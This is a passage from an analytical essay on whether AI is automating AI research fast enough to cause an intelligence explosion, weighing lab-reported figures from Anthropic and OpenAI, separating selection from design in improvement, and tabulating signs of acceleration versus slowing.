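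Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at leading laboratories. Laboratory staff see unpublished results, but they also work among people who expect AI to improve quickly, and their employers benefit from that expectation. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a similar split over the present use of AI in research. Some observers see this as the beginning of Good's feedback loop, while others compare it to replacing paper with spreadsheets.

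### What the laboratories report

Anthropic has published an index of the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads while people supervise at a high level. That share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the index depends partly on the judgement of the systems it is meant to measure.

If the quarter of the work that Claude led took no time and everything else took as long as before, projects would finish about 35% faster. But that quarter of the work may not have accounted for a quarter of the time. The speed-up could be greater if Claude took on the slowest tasks, or smaller if it mostly did work that nobody would otherwise have bothered to do. Anthropic has also reported no sustained twofold acceleration in progress, which is consistent with a modest effect.

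Code is an even less direct measure of progress. AI's share of the code that Anthropic approves rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* traces the change from early chatbots that wrote short snippets to agents that write whole files. Cunningham and colleagues cite the same essay's figure that each engineer now merges about eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. This doesn't show that progress is eight times as fast, since some of the code may be verbose or do unimportant jobs.

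Anthropic also tested whether its models can choose the next step in a research project, which is closer to the judgement that research requires. Claude models from 2025 made better decisions than people half the time, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. This is a significant advance, though choosing the next step in an existing project is easier than deciding which project to start.

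OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention.

OpenAI's researchers are using agents much more. A chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. The steepest rise came after late July, when Willison guesses staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The higher spending suggests that researchers find the agents useful, but it doesn't show how much faster the next model will arrive.

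All of these figures come from the companies themselves, and outsiders can't check most of them. The companies have reasons to exaggerate the figures, such as attracting investors, or to understate them, such as avoiding regulation. More importantly, the figures mostly measure how much work AI does. To estimate m, a laboratory would have to publish how much total research output changes when a better model replaces the old one.

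### Selection and design in the feedback

The growth equation treats research as a single input and doesn't distinguish between selecting among variants and designing better ones. For a single round, the two can be separated in the same way as the terms of the Price equation. The gain from the current system to the best new version is

(average new version − current system) + (best new version − average new version)

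The first term is the contribution of design, less anything lost in training. The second is the contribution of selection.

Suppose an AI system proposes ten changes to its training method. On average they lower the score by 2 points, but the best one raises it by 3. A laboratory that adopted a change at random would lose 2 points on average, so design contributes −2 points and selection contributes 5. Now suppose a better system proposes ten changes that raise the score by 1 point on average, and the best one raises it by 6. The gain per round has doubled from 3 points to 6, and the whole increase comes from better proposals, because selection still contributes 5 points.

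Published results suggest that much of the current improvement comes from selection. AIDE² accepted only seven of the 99 proposals in its main run. People working on the NanoGPT speedrun told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that failed. The share of computing that OpenAI spent on experiments also suggests a large role for selection, although experiments also teach researchers things that help them design the next attempt. None of the laboratories' measures separates the effect of selection from the effect of this learning.

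Selection alone is unlikely to make progress run away, because testing more variants of the same kind adds less and less. For each gain to speed up the next, the search must also improve. Better systems might propose better changes, run tests faster or more cheaply, or judge results more accurately. Good described the first of these. The other two make selection more effective, so they can also contribute to r.

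Deciding what to work on comes before either term. Chen and colleagues divide setting research directions into checking whether a result is good and choosing what is worth checking. Their ranking of evaluators applies only to checking results. If people keep choosing what is worth checking, that could become the human task that limits everything else.

### Signs of acceleration and slowing

The table lists measurements that would help distinguish runaway improvement from ordinary fast progress. Any one of them could mislead, so agreement among several would be much stronger evidence.

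| What to measure | Sign of acceleration | Sign of slowing |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each doubling of software efficiency, with staff and computing power held constant or corrected for | It shortens over several doublings | It lengthens, or shortens only when budgets grow |
| Extra research output per point of capability | It rises above about 15% and stays there | It levels off below that |
| Cost to AI agents of the next 1% gain on a fixed task | It falls even after the easy gains have gone | It rises with every gain |
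| Type of improvement that AI finds | It spreads from speeding up code to new architectures and better data | It stays within tasks that are easy to check |
| Use of computing power | The same experiments yield more progress | Promising ideas wait longer for chips |
| Human time per finished project | It keeps falling, including time spent choosing directions | It settles at a minimum |
| Length of training runs | Runs get shorter without smaller gains | Runs stay as long or get longer |

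The first measurement is the most direct but may come too late. With b = 1 and r = 1.2, each doubling takes only 13% less time than the one before, and errors in measuring efficiency could easily hide the difference. The doubling time halves only after five doublings, when software is already 32 times better.

The second could give an earlier warning. A laboratory could randomly assign similar research projects to teams using its newest model and teams using the previous one, with the same staff, chips and deadline. As a cheaper supplement, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would add little, computing power is probably the bottleneck, and better AI researchers would be unlikely to start runaway improvement until that changed.
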